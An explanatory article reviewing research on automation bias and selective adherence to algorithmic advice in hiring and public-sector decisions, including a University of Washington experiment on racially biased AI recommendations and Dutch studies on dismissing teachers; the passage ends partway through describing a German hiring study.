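# Automation bias in hiring: when people follow AI recommendations, including those that contradict stereotypes

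## What is automation bias, and how does it differ from reasonable trust?

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid's advice, or to miss what it fails to flag, despite available information that the aid is wrong. The idea grew out of research on aviation, where computers monitor the aircraft and suggest actions to pilots. It now matters in hiring because employers often use software to recommend applicants and expect the person making the final choice to catch the software's errors.

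A recruiter filling a post for a computer systems analyst has five résumés, can send three people to interview, and can see which candidates a program recommends. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) describes a University of Washington experiment that gave online volunteers almost exactly this task. This arrangement, in which a person can review or change the system's output before it takes effect, is usually called a human in the loop. It is common in recruitment. The paper cites a 2024 figure from Resume Builder that only 21% of companies reject applicants without human review.

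A recruiter makes an error of commission by acting on wrong advice, such as when the program marks a candidate and the recruiter sends them through even though their résumé shows a work history in a different occupation. An error of omission is a failure to notice something because the program did not flag it. For example, the program might leave a strong candidate unmarked, and the recruiter might assume the candidate is unsuitable and never read the résumé properly. A decision that departs from the program's recommendation is called an override. A recruiter who follows good advice after a fair look at the résumés has not made an error.

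### The cockpit experiments

The distinction between the two errors comes from work in the 1990s by the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier and their colleagues. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 undergraduates flew eight short simulated flights. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them which button to press, while the other half had only their gauges and a map. The aided students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges were always accurate.

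Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six that needed a response and gave a wrong instruction on six others. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, though their instruments contradicted all six, and only one student followed none.

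Pilots made the same kind of mistake. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which virtually all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message. Five other indicators of fire were available. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots wrote that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

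Yet the aid helped the students overall. Those who had it responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for those who did not, and the whole gain came from the 88 events on which the aid was right. Relying on it was reasonable on average, but a student who always obeyed it would have scored 88, about the same as the aided students did. The instruments were always right, so students who treated the aid as a prompt to check them could have done much better. Automation bias accounts for much of that shortfall. An inflated opinion of the aid does not explain the bias, because the students underrated it, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%.

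This is one reason researchers separate trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is what a person does. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats over-reliance as a behaviour and notes that people may also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. Conversely, a person can trust a system without following its recommendation. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied child-welfare hotline workers who see a computed risk score for each call. A worker may trust the score as a measure of risk and still decide against it because something the caller said matters more in that case. A recruiter may likewise accept that a program measures experience well but override it because of something it does not measure.

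Reasonable trust depends on the case at hand as well as the system's general record. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies, describes the standard as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

People also err in the opposite direction, by giving an algorithm's advice less weight than its accuracy warrants. This is called algorithm aversion, a term from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In the paper's first experiment, 361 people played an admissions officer and used real business students' application data to predict how well the students had done. A statistical model made predictions from the same data. Some participants first saw how the model's forecasts, their own, or both compared with the true results. Everyone then chose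 whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine a cash bonus.

Participants who had seen the model perform, and so had seen it err, were less likely to choose it. Choosing against the model cost them money, since its forecasts correlated with the real outcomes at 0.53 and the human forecasts at 0.16. Across the five experiments, 83% of the people who saw both track records saw the model beat the human, yet the group that saw both was among the least likely to bet on the model.

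Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found what looks like the reverse. They asked 202 people to guess someone's weight from a photograph, showed them an estimate of 163 pounds (the true weight was 164), and let them guess again. Some participants read that the estimate came from an algorithm, others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. The outcome was the "weight on advice":

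weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)

Someone who first estimates 143 pounds, reads advice of 163 and settles on 153 has moved halfway toward the advice, giving it a weight of 0.5. Participants gave the advice an average weight of 0.45 when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm and 0.30 when it was labeled as coming from people. Algorithm appreciation is the tendency to give the same advice more weight when it appears to come from an algorithm.

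Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation conflict less than their names suggest. Dietvorst's participants showed aversion after watching the model make mistakes, while Logg's participants had seen no mistakes. Logg and colleagues point out that Dietvorst's control groups, who had no experience of the model, chose it more often than they chose the human forecaster. Appreciation weakened when people had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, which is closer to a recruiter's position than a choice between two outside advisers.

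Algorithm appreciation is also different from automation bias. The estimate of 163 pounds averaged the guesses of 415 people and was almost perfect, so it arguably deserved far more weight than the 0.45 participants gave it. They underused the algorithm even though they preferred it to other people.

### Agreement, influence and error

The adherence rate is the share of recruiters' decisions that match a program's recommendations, whatever the reason for the match. It is easy for an employer to collect, but it is a poor measure of the program's influence because recruiters might have made many of the same choices alone. To check this, the employer needs the unaided baseline, which is what the same or comparable people choose when they see no recommendation.

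If recruiters agree with the advice 90% of the time but would have chosen the same candidates 85% of the time unaided, the advice produced a net change of about 5 decisions in 100. If they would have chosen the same candidates only 50% of the time, the net change would be about 40. A net change of five could also mean that the advice moved eight decisions towards the recommendation and three away from it. Raees and Papangelis note that agreement alone does not show how the advice affected the person. An experimenter can measure that effect by showing one group no recommendation, or by recording each person's choice before and after the advice appears.

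Good advice should change some decisions, so being influenced by a recommendation is not in itself an error. Relying on it is a mistake if the recommendation is wrong.

| | Recruiter follows the advice | Recruiter overrides the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| Advice is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate override |

Over-reliance means following wrong advice. The adherence rate also counts appropriate reliance, which is following correct advice, so it can't distinguish the two. If a program is right about 90 of 100 candidates, two recruiters could each follow it 90 times with very different results. One might accept all 90 correct recommendations and override the ten wrong ones. The other might accept all ten wrong recommendations and 80 correct ones, and override the remaining ten correct ones. Both would have an adherence rate of 90%,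 even though only the first recruiter caught any of the program's errors.

Some researchers define over-reliance more narrowly by comparing a person's answers before and after the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines it as switching from a right decision to a wrong one after receiving wrong advice. A person who was already wrong and stayed wrong does not count, because the advice didn't change their decision. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, applied a similar test and found under-reliance of 3.9% and over-reliance of 1.7%. Within the same task, over-reliance rose above 10% when two AI systems gave the same wrong answer.

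All of this requires someone to know the right answer, and in hiring people seldom do. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that much of the research on automation bias used diagnostic tasks, where a person could in principle establish the truth, as the students could by reading a gauge. A recruiter is predicting future performance, and rejected candidates never get to show how they would have done. Under the European Union's AI Act, human overseers should remain aware of automation bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the bias will be hard to prove when nobody can identify the unbiased outcome.

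Experimenters can get around this in two ways. They can plant a recommendation that the candidate's file plainly contradicts, which tests for automation bias in the strict sense, or they can match the candidates for quality and see whether the advice changes who gets picked. Wilson and colleagues matched their four qualified candidates, so their experiment measures how much advice changes choices between near-equals. No single pick between such candidates is a mistake, but a consistent preference for one race across many picks would be evidence of bias.

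### Stereotypes and selective adherence

Which candidate the program favours may matter a good deal if the advice involves a social stereotype, a widely shared belief that links a group with a trait or role. People can know a stereotype and respond to it without endorsing it.

The stereotype in the Washington experiment associates White people with high-status work and Black, Hispanic or Asian people with low-status work. Wilson and colleagues used pay as a guide to status. High-status occupations, such as nurse practitioner and computer systems analyst, paid about $110,000 to $135,000 a year, and low-status ones, such as housekeeper and usher, paid about $30,000 to $35,000.

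They measured the stereotype in two ways. An implicit association test times people as they sort words and pictures into paired categories. Faster sorting when "White" shares a key with "high status" indicates a stronger mental link between the two. A questionnaire also asked participants directly how competent they thought each group was. On the timed test, the link between White identity and high status had a standardised size of 0.26 compared with Black identity, 0.40 with Asian and 0.47 with Hispanic, all small by the usual convention. The stated beliefs were far stronger for the Black and Hispanic comparisons, at 1.79 and 2.09, but close to zero for the Asian one, at 0.11. The strength of the stereotype about Asian candidates therefore depends on which measure is used.

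A stereotype-consistent recommendation favours the group that the stereotype links to the role, such as a White candidate for the systems analyst post. A stereotype-contradicting recommendation favours the other group, such as a Black candidate for the same post. Some papers call these "congruent" and "incongruent" advice. The labels depend on the job, so recommending a White candidate for a housekeeping post contradicts the stereotype.

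Selective adherence means following advice more often when it matches a stereotype or prior belief about the person being judged. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, derived the idea from research on motivated reasoning, which finds that people give more weight to information that fits their beliefs and contest information that does not. They distinguished it from automation bias, in which a person defers by default, whoever the advice favours. A person who adheres selectively accepts errors that fit the stereotype and scrutinises only advice that contradicts it. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also compared algorithmic advice with the same advice from a human expert, since people who defer equally to both may be deferring to advice in general rather than to algorithms in particular.

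The unaided baseline matters here as well, because a recruiter's own preference can look like selective adherence. With no program, a recruiter might choose the White candidate over an equally qualified Black candidate 60 times in 100. If the recruiter then ignores the program's advice, those choices will still match advice that favours White candidates 60% of the time and advice that favours Black candidates 40% of the time. This 20-point gap comes only from the recruiter's own preference. If the program raised the two figures to 80% and 60%, the gap would be just as wide, though each kind of advice would have moved choices by the same 20 points.

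## How far did biased recommendations change choices in the University of Washington experiment?

Volunteers in the University of Washington experiment who saw severely biased advice favoured the same race as the advice in 85% to 91% of scenarios. Without advice, they favoured White candidates about half the time for high-status jobs and 41% of the time for low-status jobs. They followed the advice at almost the same rate whether it fitted the stereotype about race and status or contradicted it. This is a large effect, but the recommended candidates were about as well qualified as their main rivals, so participants could follow the advice without choosing someone clearly weaker.

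### The screening task

Wilson and colleagues recruited 575 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and got usable data from 528 of them. All lived in the United States and spoke fluent English. Their average age was 39, and about 70% were White. Some had hired or managed people, but the researchers did not seek out recruiters. Each person received $8.65 for about 25 minutes' work.

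Each participant screened candidates for either high-status or low-status jobs, with eight jobs of each kind in the experiment. ChatGPT-4o wrote eight work histories for every job, and 40 other people on Prolific rated how well each history qualified someone for it. The researchers kept the four histories with the most similar ratings. They then added men's names and club memberships that signalled race, such as Gary O'Brien for a White candidate or treasurer of the Asian Student Union for an Asian one. The raters never saw those details, so apparent race could not have affected their ratings.

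The histories in the final sets were matched closely for most jobs, with weak differences for 12 jobs, moderate differences for three and strong differences for one (home health aide). Each history received only about five ratings.

Each scenario contained five résumés. Two were from White candidates and two were from candidates of one other group, which was Black, Asian or Hispanic depending on the participant. The fifth candidate was clearly unqualified because his work history was in a different occupation. Participants had four minutes to read the résumés and had to choose three people to interview. When participants were shown AI recommendations, a green tick marked the recommended candidates and a red cross marked the rest.

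Everyone completed four scenarios. The first had no advice, which gave the researchers an unaided baseline. The other three came in random order:

- Neutral advice recommended one White and one non-White candidate.
- Moderately biased advice favoured one race at rates copied from real language models.
- Severely biased advice recommended both qualified candidates of one race and neither of the other.

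The program never recommended the unqualified candidate. Each participant saw only one type of biased advice, either "congruent" or "incongruent" in the paper's terms, so no participant could compare the two.

There were only two qualified candidates from each group, so anyone who picked three qualified people had to take two from one group and one from the other. The outcome measure was which group got the majority. The researchers then fitted a statistical model to estimate *p*, the probability that White candidates got it:

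log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = advice + job status + race pairing + task order + interactions + participant + job

The left side is the log-odds of a White majority. The interaction terms let the effect of advice differ between high-status and low-status jobs, and the last two terms allow for people or jobs that consistently lean one way. The model includes task order, which is whether someone took the implicit association test before or after screening, because taking it first seemed to make choices somewhat less stereotyped.

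### Where the moderate bias came from

The program in the experiment was a simulation, but its moderate bias came from three real embedding models: E5-Mistral, GritLM and SFR-Embedding-Mistral. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and gives similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. A screening tool can use one to rank résumés by how closely each matches a job description. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

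similarity = (*r* · *d*) ÷ (|*r*| × |*d*|)

Here *r* is the résumé's vector and *d* is the job description's. The score is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction.

Wilson and colleagues used a method from Wilson and Caliskan's 2024 audit. They combined the validated work histories with every name on their list, which produced 16,384 résumés, and scored each one against several wordings of the relevant job description. They compared White candidates with one other group at a time and calculated the White share of the top-scoring 10%. In a comparison of White and Black candidates for one job, there were 512 résumés, half with White names, so the top 10% was about 51. If 43 of those 51 had White names, the White share was 84%. An unbiased model would have given a share near 50%, because the work histories were identical across groups.

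The models usually favoured White candidates. Across 48 tests, each pairing one model with one job, they significantly favoured White over Black candidates in 44, White over Asian candidates in 43 and White over Hispanic candidates in 35. The researchers averaged how often the models favoured White candidates and had the simulated program do so at the same rates. For high-status jobs, it favoured White candidates over Black candidates 83.5% of the time, over Asian candidates 76.5% and over Hispanic candidates 61.0%. The researchers reversed these rates to create the opposite bias.

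The 83.5% figure is the average of 69% for high-status jobs whose workers resemble the US population and 98% for those whose workers do not. All three models are built on the same underlying language model, so they are not three independent samples of the market. In *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) re-examined the data from the 2024 audit and argued that any estimate of bias should state how uncertain it is. They found that evaluations of hiring tools left out estimates of variability 75% of the time.

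Other kinds of model can have different biases. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes an audit of more than 360,000 résumés in which leading chatbot models scored Black men too low but Black women too high. So although the moderate condition realistically imitates three particular models, it provides little evidence of how biased a typical hiring product is.

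The derivation also made the labels misleading for low-status jobs. The embedding models favoured White candidates for these jobs too, at an average rate of 76.5%. Wilson and colleagues called this advice "congruent", although it contradicted the stereotype. Anyone comparing "congruent" with "incongruent" moderate advice for low-status jobs would therefore get the comparison backwards. The severe conditions do not have this problem, because the researchers used the stereotype to set the direction of the advice.

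### What participants chose

The table gives the model's estimates, with changes in percentage points. A choice favours White candidates when two of the three picks are White.

| Jobs | Advice | Recommendations favouring White candidates | Choices favouring White candidates | Change from unaided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-status | None | – | 49.3% | – |
| High-status | Neutral | 50.0% | 48.8% | −0.5 |
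| High-status | Moderate, towards White | 73.7% | 75.0% | +25.7 |
| High-status | Moderate, towards non-White | 26.3% | 25.0% | −24.3 |
| High-status | Severe, stereotype-consistent | 100% | 90.4% | +41.1 |
| High-status | Severe, stereotype-contradicting | 0% | 9.3% | −40.0 |
| Low-status | None | – | 41.4% | – |
| Low-status | Neutral | 50.0% | 53.7% | +12.3 |
| Low-status | Moderate, towards White | 76.5% | 70.4% | +29.0 |
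| Low-status | Moderate, towards non-White | 23.5% | 22.7% | −18.7 |
| Low-status | Severe, stereotype-consistent | 0% | 13.8% | −27.6 |
| Low-status | Severe, stereotype-contradicting | 100% | 84.8% | +43.4 |

The adherence rate under severe advice is the share of choices that favoured whichever group the program recommended. For high-status jobs, participants followed stereotype-consistent advice 90.4% of the time and stereotype-contradicting advice 90.7% of the time. For low-status jobs, the rates were 86.2% and 84.8%. *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025) reports that the high-status difference was not statistically significant. If the exclusions fell evenly, each of the four rates is based on roughly 120 choices, so a true difference of seven or eight points could have gone undetected. A large preference for stereotype-consistent advice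 would probably have shown up.

Comparing these rates with choices made without AI advice makes little difference to the results for high-status jobs, because those unaided choices were almost evenly split. Severely biased advice moved them by about 40 percentage points in either direction. For low-status jobs, advice that matched the stereotype moved choices by 27.6 points and advice that contradicted it moved them by 43.4, so the contradicting advice had more influence by this measure.

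Part of that gap exists because choices could shift further in one direction than the other. Participants already favoured non-White candidates for low-status jobs 58.6% of the time, so advice in that direction could add at most 41.4 percentage points. Advice favouring non-White candidates produced 67% of the largest possible shift, while advice favouring White candidates produced 74%. For high-status jobs, the figure was 81% in both directions.

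The baseline for low-status jobs is uncertain. Participants favoured White candidates 41.4% of the time without advice and 53.7% of the time with neutral advice, a difference that was not statistically significant. Measured from the neutral condition, the order reverses, with stereotype-consistent advice moving choices more (39.9 points) than stereotype-contradicting advice (31.1 points). A good argument for using the neutral condition is that the unaided scenario always came first, so practice or fatigue could have affected the comparison, whereas neutral and biased advice came in random order. Since the answer depends on the baseline, the experiment does not firmly establish that either kind of advice had more influence.

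Participants' responses to the advice also did not differ significantly between comparisons of White candidates with Black, Asian or Hispanic ones. Adding participants' implicit association test scores and stated beliefs about race and status did not significantly improve the statistical model's fit.

Participants who followed severe advice chose both recommended candidates and one other, while those who departed from it chose one recommended candidate and two others, a difference of one interview place. A 90% adherence rate therefore does not mean that White candidates received 90% of the interviews. For high-status jobs, severe advice favouring White candidates raised their average share of the three places from about 50% to 63%, and the design capped that share at 67%. A recruiter free to choose only White candidates could produce a much larger disparity.

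Under moderate bias, participants favoured White candidates about as often as the program did. For high-status jobs, for example, 73.7% of recommendations and 75.0% of choices favoured them. None of the four choice rates under moderate bias differed significantly from the corresponding recommendation rate, and Wilson and colleagues take this as evidence that participants followed the recommendations very closely.

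That is slightly too strong, because two averages can match even when many individual choices depart from the advice. Suppose that each moderate scenario favoured one race, and that participants followed the advice 90% of the time. They would choose White candidates in 66.3% of scenarios by following the advice (90% of the 73.7% in which the program favoured White candidates) and in another 2.6% by rejecting advice that favoured non-White candidates. The total would be 69%, less than five points below the program's own rate. Each moderate figure is based on only about 70 choices, too few to detect a gap of that size reliably.

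The University of Washington press release suggests that people may have recognised the severe bias, because they followed the advice around 90% of the time rather than nearly always. However, participants could have been equally willing to override moderately and severely biased advice and still have produced a larger gap between their average choices and the advice under severe bias. When every recommendation favours the same race, every departure moves the average away from the advice, whereas under moderate bias some departures cancel out.

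### People who called the advice unimportant

After screening, about 15% of participants said the recommendations had not been important to their decisions. These participants followed severe stereotype-consistent advice less than the others did, and their choices differed from their unaided choices by an average of only 4 points. But severe stereotype-contradicting advice shifted their choices by 49.3 points, and they were as susceptible to it as people who considered the recommendations important.

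The advice influenced even people who rated it as poor. For high-status jobs, severely biased advice favouring non-White candidates lowered their probability of favouring White candidates by 44.6 percentage points.

Wilson and colleagues explain the contrast by how obvious the bias was. A program that recommends White candidates for professional jobs and non-White candidates for menial ones follows a familiar pattern of discrimination. Sceptical participants may have recognised this pattern and ignored the advice, but they may not have been looking for a program that favoured Black candidates for management jobs or White candidates for cleaning jobs. Wilson summarised the general finding in the University of Washington release: "Unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases."

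The explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it directly. The survey covered the importance and quality of the advice, but not whether participants had noticed any racial bias. Participants also had little chance to notice it, because each saw only one severe scenario, in which the program recommended two candidates of the same race. A program choosing two of the four qualified candidates at random would pick both White candidates one time in six, so one such result is weak evidence of bias.

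The full sample provides an indirect test of whether obvious bias put people off, but the results are inconclusive. If 15% of participants moved 45 points less under stereotype-consistent advice and everyone else responded equally to both kinds, the average shift should be about 7 points smaller under stereotype-consistent advice. Measured from unaided choices, it was smaller by about that much, at 34.4 points against 41.7 for stereotype-contradicting advice, but the whole difference comes from the low-status jobs, where the baseline is uncertain. Measured from neutral advice, the shift was larger under stereotype-consistent advice, at 40.8 points against 35.3.

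There were also few sceptics, about 79 of 528 people (15%). If they were spread evenly, only about 40 saw each direction of bias. Just 8% called the advice poor, so the 44.6-point figure would come from roughly ten people. Wilson and colleagues call this part of the analysis exploratory, and they selected its variables with a stepwise procedure that they say is unsuitable for testing hypotheses.

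Another difficulty is that participants rated the advice after making their choices. Someone who had just disagreed with the program might call it unimportant for that reason, so the rating could be a result of the choice it is supposed to explain. This could account for the small shift under stereotype-consistent advice, but not for why people who called the advice unimportant followed it so closely when it contradicted the stereotype. They may have believed they had reached the same choices on their own, since the recommended candidates' résumés were as strong as the others'.

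That last finding still gives employers reason to be cautious about relying on reviewers' own accounts, because a reviewer may sincerely report that the software did not influence a decision when it did.

### Tied candidates, volunteers and discarded trials

The most important limit on the 90% figure is that the qualified candidates were nearly tied. Participants had to leave out one of four suitable people, and had little basis in the résumés for deciding which. Using a green tick to break the tie was not careless, especially for someone with four minutes to read five résumés and no information about the program's accuracy.

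The experiment included no case in which the evidence contradicted the advice. The researchers could have created one by having the program recommend the unqualified candidate, then counted how many participants noticed that his experience was in another occupation. Because the program never recommended him, the results cannot show how often people would follow a plainly wrong recommendation, and no individual choice counts as automation bias in the strict sense.

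The results show that a person reviewing a program's recommendations may fail to remove a racial preference from them. This matters whenever more applicants are good enough to interview than there are places. The 90% figure should not be applied to candidates who differ clearly in quality.

The participants were also volunteers with nothing at stake. They were asked to pretend to screen résumés, with the program introduced as a new tool to help with hiring decisions. A recruiter may know the job, answer to a hiring manager and have seen the software make mistakes. Hiring experience did not significantly predict choices in the experiment, but the survey question covered anyone who had ever hired or managed people, so this result is a poor substitute for testing professionals, who can behave differently. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, cites several studies in which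 judges frequently overrode algorithmic advice.

Simulating the program let the researchers set the exact level of bias, including levels that may not exist in any real product, without access to companies' private hiring data. But the setup was less realistic, because participants saw ticks and crosses, whereas some commercial tools give scores or rankings, and they had to choose exactly three people. All the candidates were men. Wilson and colleagues call for further studies with scores, a variable number of picks and experienced recruiters.

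The researchers also discarded a third of the 2,300 scenarios that their 575 participants completed, leaving 1,526 for analysis. In 345 of the 774 discarded scenarios, the participant had picked the unqualified candidate, which the researchers took as a sign of inattention. Such checks are common, but this one could have biased the adherence rate in either direction. Some of the excluded people may have ignored the advice and read the résumés badly. Others may have accepted both recommended candidates and filled the third place at random, in which case the exclusion removed some of the most uncritical followers.

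The researchers excluded the other 429 scenarios because of a display error. In the first wave of the study, the program recommended candidates at the wrong rates in the neutral and moderate conditions. The researchers kept that wave's unaided and severe scenarios after finding that the responses did not differ significantly from those in later waves. The error weakens the neutral and moderate estimates most, because it reduced the number of choices they were based on. It removed no scenarios from the severe estimates, including the 90% figure.

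### How the press reported the 90% figure

Some coverage wrongly described the volunteers as professionals. Norton (2026) did so in the headline, *Recruiters Follow AI’s Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*. An HR Dive news brief opened by stating that "human recruiters" largely adopt the biases of their AI tools. The University of Washington release had correctly described the participants as people recruited online through Prolific.

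Norton also wrote that the researchers had concluded that biased recommendations changed reviewers' idea of a qualified candidate. The experiment did not measure this, because participants chose three people without rating the candidates' qualifications. They may have considered all four suitable candidates equally good and used the program's recommendations to choose among them.

The paper *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* also misreports the figure, attributing the 90% rate to "moderately biased AI". That rate came from scenarios for high-status jobs in which the AI was severely biased. Under moderate bias, participants sided with the group that the program tended to favour 70% to 77% of the time.

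## Do people follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype?

Some experiments have found that people follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype, but the differences are small and one experiment found the opposite. The Washington volunteers followed severely biased advice about equally often whether it fitted the stereotype or contradicted it. Automation bias would produce that result. Selective adherence, in which people accept advice that fits a stereotype and look for mistakes in other advice, should make them follow the stereotypical advice more often.

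Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also predicted that the gap would be wider when the advice came from an algorithm than from a person. A computed score looks neutral, so it could give people a respectable reason for a decision they would otherwise hesitate to make. People may also feel less responsible when a machine seems to be in charge. The researchers tested these ideas in the Netherlands with three experiments about dismissing teachers.

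### Dismissing a teacher

Participants played members of a school board that had hired three teachers for a trial year and could keep only two. For each teacher, they saw a short written evaluation by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted her future performance. Half the participants read that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the score, and half read that consultants had. Both groups read that the score was 95% accurate. Ordinary citizens can sit on Dutch school boards, so laypeople could plausibly face such a decision. The idea for the scenario came from the case of Sarah Wysocki, an American teacher who lost her job over an algorithm's score despite a good record.

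The three teachers' scores were 4, 6 and 8. The teacher with the 4 had either the best written evaluation or a mixed one, never the worst, so participants had to choose between dismissing the teacher with the lowest score and dismissing the teacher with the worst evaluation. The Washington experiment, whose candidates were closely matched, had no such conflict.

In study 1 (February 2020, 605 people), 11.5% of those given the algorithm's score dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher, as did 11.9% of those given the human experts' score. About four in five people in each group followed the written evaluation instead.

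Even these low figures overstate the score's influence, because some participants dismissed the third teacher, who had neither the lowest score nor the worst evaluation. In the algorithm group, 11.2% did this, almost as many as dismissed the teacher who scored 4. Across the first two studies combined, 11.1% of people given the algorithm's score dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher and 9.0% dismissed the third. The comparison is reasonably fair because the researchers randomly varied which of these two teachers had the better evaluation. It suggests that a low score from the algorithm raised a teacher's chance of dismissal by only about two percentage points. The same calculation gives about three points for the human experts' score.

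This is a rough estimate, because no group made the choice without seeing scores. The people who followed the score may not have been wrong, since anyone who believed the 95% figure had good reason to take a low score seriously. The experiment does show that people can readily set a score aside when they have other evidence they find more convincing.

### A Moroccan-Dutch surname

In Study 2, 904 people did the same task in March 2020. For about half of them, the teacher with the lowest score had the surname El Amrani, which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. For the rest, she had a typical Dutch surname. The researchers chose this minority because people in the Netherlands often stereotype it negatively. They compared the two surnames among the 792 participants of Dutch descent.

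These participants dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher 12.3% of the time when she had the Moroccan-Dutch name El Amrani and 8.6% of the time when she had a Dutch name. The gap of 3.7 percentage points amounts to about 14 extra dismissals among the 383 people who saw the Moroccan-Dutch name. The odds ratio was 1.50, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.95 to 2.40. Odds are the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it does not, so an odds ratio differs from a ratio of probabilities. The probability of dismissal was 43% higher with the Moroccan-Dutch name, not 50% higher as the paper's wording implies.

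The result was statistically significant on a one-sided test (*p* = .04), which can detect a difference only in the predicted direction, but not on the more common two-sided test (*p* = .08). The one-sided test was legitimate because Alon-Barkat and Busuioc had registered their prediction in advance.

The gap was 6.7 points among participants who thought human experts had produced the score, but only 1.0 point among those with an algorithm's score. With groups of about 200 people, the true gap for the algorithm's score could be anything from about five points in El Amrani's favour to seven points against her. The two gaps did not differ significantly (*p* = .15), so the study does not establish that people treat the two kinds of advice differently. But it provides very little direct evidence of selective adherence to algorithms, and no sign that algorithms make the problem worse.

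Another problem is that the teacher with the Moroccan-Dutch surname, El Amrani, always had the lowest score. No participant saw her with an 8 or without a score. Prejudiced participants might have dismissed her more often whatever her score, which would be ordinary discrimination. To show that people used the advice selectively, the study would have had to vary surname and score independently.

On the other hand, the experiment may have understated the gap. Surveys often fail to detect discrimination because participants can guess how a fair person would answer. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc argue that finding any gap under these conditions supports their hypothesis.

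### The childcare benefits scandal

While the researchers were preparing to repeat the experiment with civil servants, a real case of a biased algorithm led the Dutch government to resign. The tax authorities had picked out high-risk claims for childcare benefits with a learning algorithm that used nationality as one of its criteria. Officials then checked the flagged claims by hand and could ask the families for more information. They wrongly accused many families, most of them with dual nationality, of fraud and demanded repayments of up to tens of thousands of euros. Some victims went bankrupt, and some families broke up. The parliamentary report *Unprecedented Injustice* appeared in December 2020, and the government resigned in mid-January 2021.

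Alon-Barkat and Busuioc see the scandal as an illustration of selective adherence. The Dutch data protection authority found that both the automated selection and the officials' own investigations were discriminatory, so human review failed as a safeguard. But this does not show whether officials trusted a flag more when it fell on a family of foreign descent. If they had accepted every flag without question, minorities would still have suffered most, because the algorithm singled them out. To tell whether officials were selective, we would need to know how often they cleared flagged families of different origins.

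In February 2021, a few weeks after the government resigned, 1,345 civil servants (41% of those invited) completed study 3. The pattern reversed among the 1,203 participants of Dutch descent, with 5.0% dismissing the lowest-scoring teacher when her name was El Amrani and 8.3% when her name was Dutch (odds ratio 0.57, two-sided *p* = .02). The table shows how often participants in studies 2 and 3 dismissed her.

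| Participants | Source of the score | Dutch surname | Moroccan-Dutch surname | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens (study 2) | Algorithm | 10.6% | 11.6% | +1.0 |
| Citizens (study 2) | Human experts | 6.2% | 12.9% | +6.7 |
| Civil servants (study 3) | Algorithm | 5.9% | 2.7% | −3.2 |
| Civil servants (study 3) | Human experts | 10.7% | 7.1% | −3.6 |

In the full sample, the civil servants were also less likely to follow the algorithm's score (4.8%) than the experts' score (8.6%).

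Alon-Barkat and Busuioc attribute both results to the scandal, which they think made officials more alert to discrimination and more suspicious of algorithms. The evidence for the suspicion is decent. About a third of the participants mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of a public body using an algorithm. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, 6.9% followed the algorithm and 8.8% followed the experts. If these people were evenly split between the two groups, then only about 3.5% of the better-informed participants followed the algorithm, while about 8.5% followed the experts. Participants who knew about public-sector algorithms apparently distrusted the algorithm's score more than the others did, but treated the experts' score almost the same.

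The case is weaker for the reversal over ethnicity, which was just as large when the score came from human experts, so distrust of algorithms cannot account for it. The scandal might still have made officials more careful about ethnic discrimination in general. But no civil servants took part before the scandal and no ordinary citizens took part after it, so its effect is impossible to separate from any difference between the two groups. The civil servants were older (55 on average, against 47), and fewer were women (28.5%, against 47.8% in study 2). They may also have had more training in treating people equally, although the researchers doubt this explanation because other studies have found discrimination among professional officials.

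Civil servants may also have wanted to look fair. A panel with links to the government invited them to take part while the country was discussing discrimination by officials. The survey promised anonymity, but some may not have trusted that promise. The scandal would have given them a stronger reason both to be fair and to appear fair, and the experiment cannot distinguish the two. The difference matters to employers because a reviewer who is careful only when watched offers applicants little protection.

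### Turkish applicants in Germany

Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024), in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, studied this question in hiring. They recruited 260 German speakers. Most lived in Germany, and most had no experience in personnel work. Each participant helped fill two jobs, an AI manager and a software developer. For each job, they saw eight male applicants with a photo, a name, a short career history and a suitability score, supposedly from an algorithm. They could change any score. The program then presented two finalists, whom the researchers had chosen in advance, and participants said whether they were satisfied with them.

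The two applicants in each pair were equally qualified. Half the participants saw an unbiased version, which gave both applicants nearly the same score. The others saw a biased version that scored Turkish applicants 10% below their German counterparts and never made them finalists.

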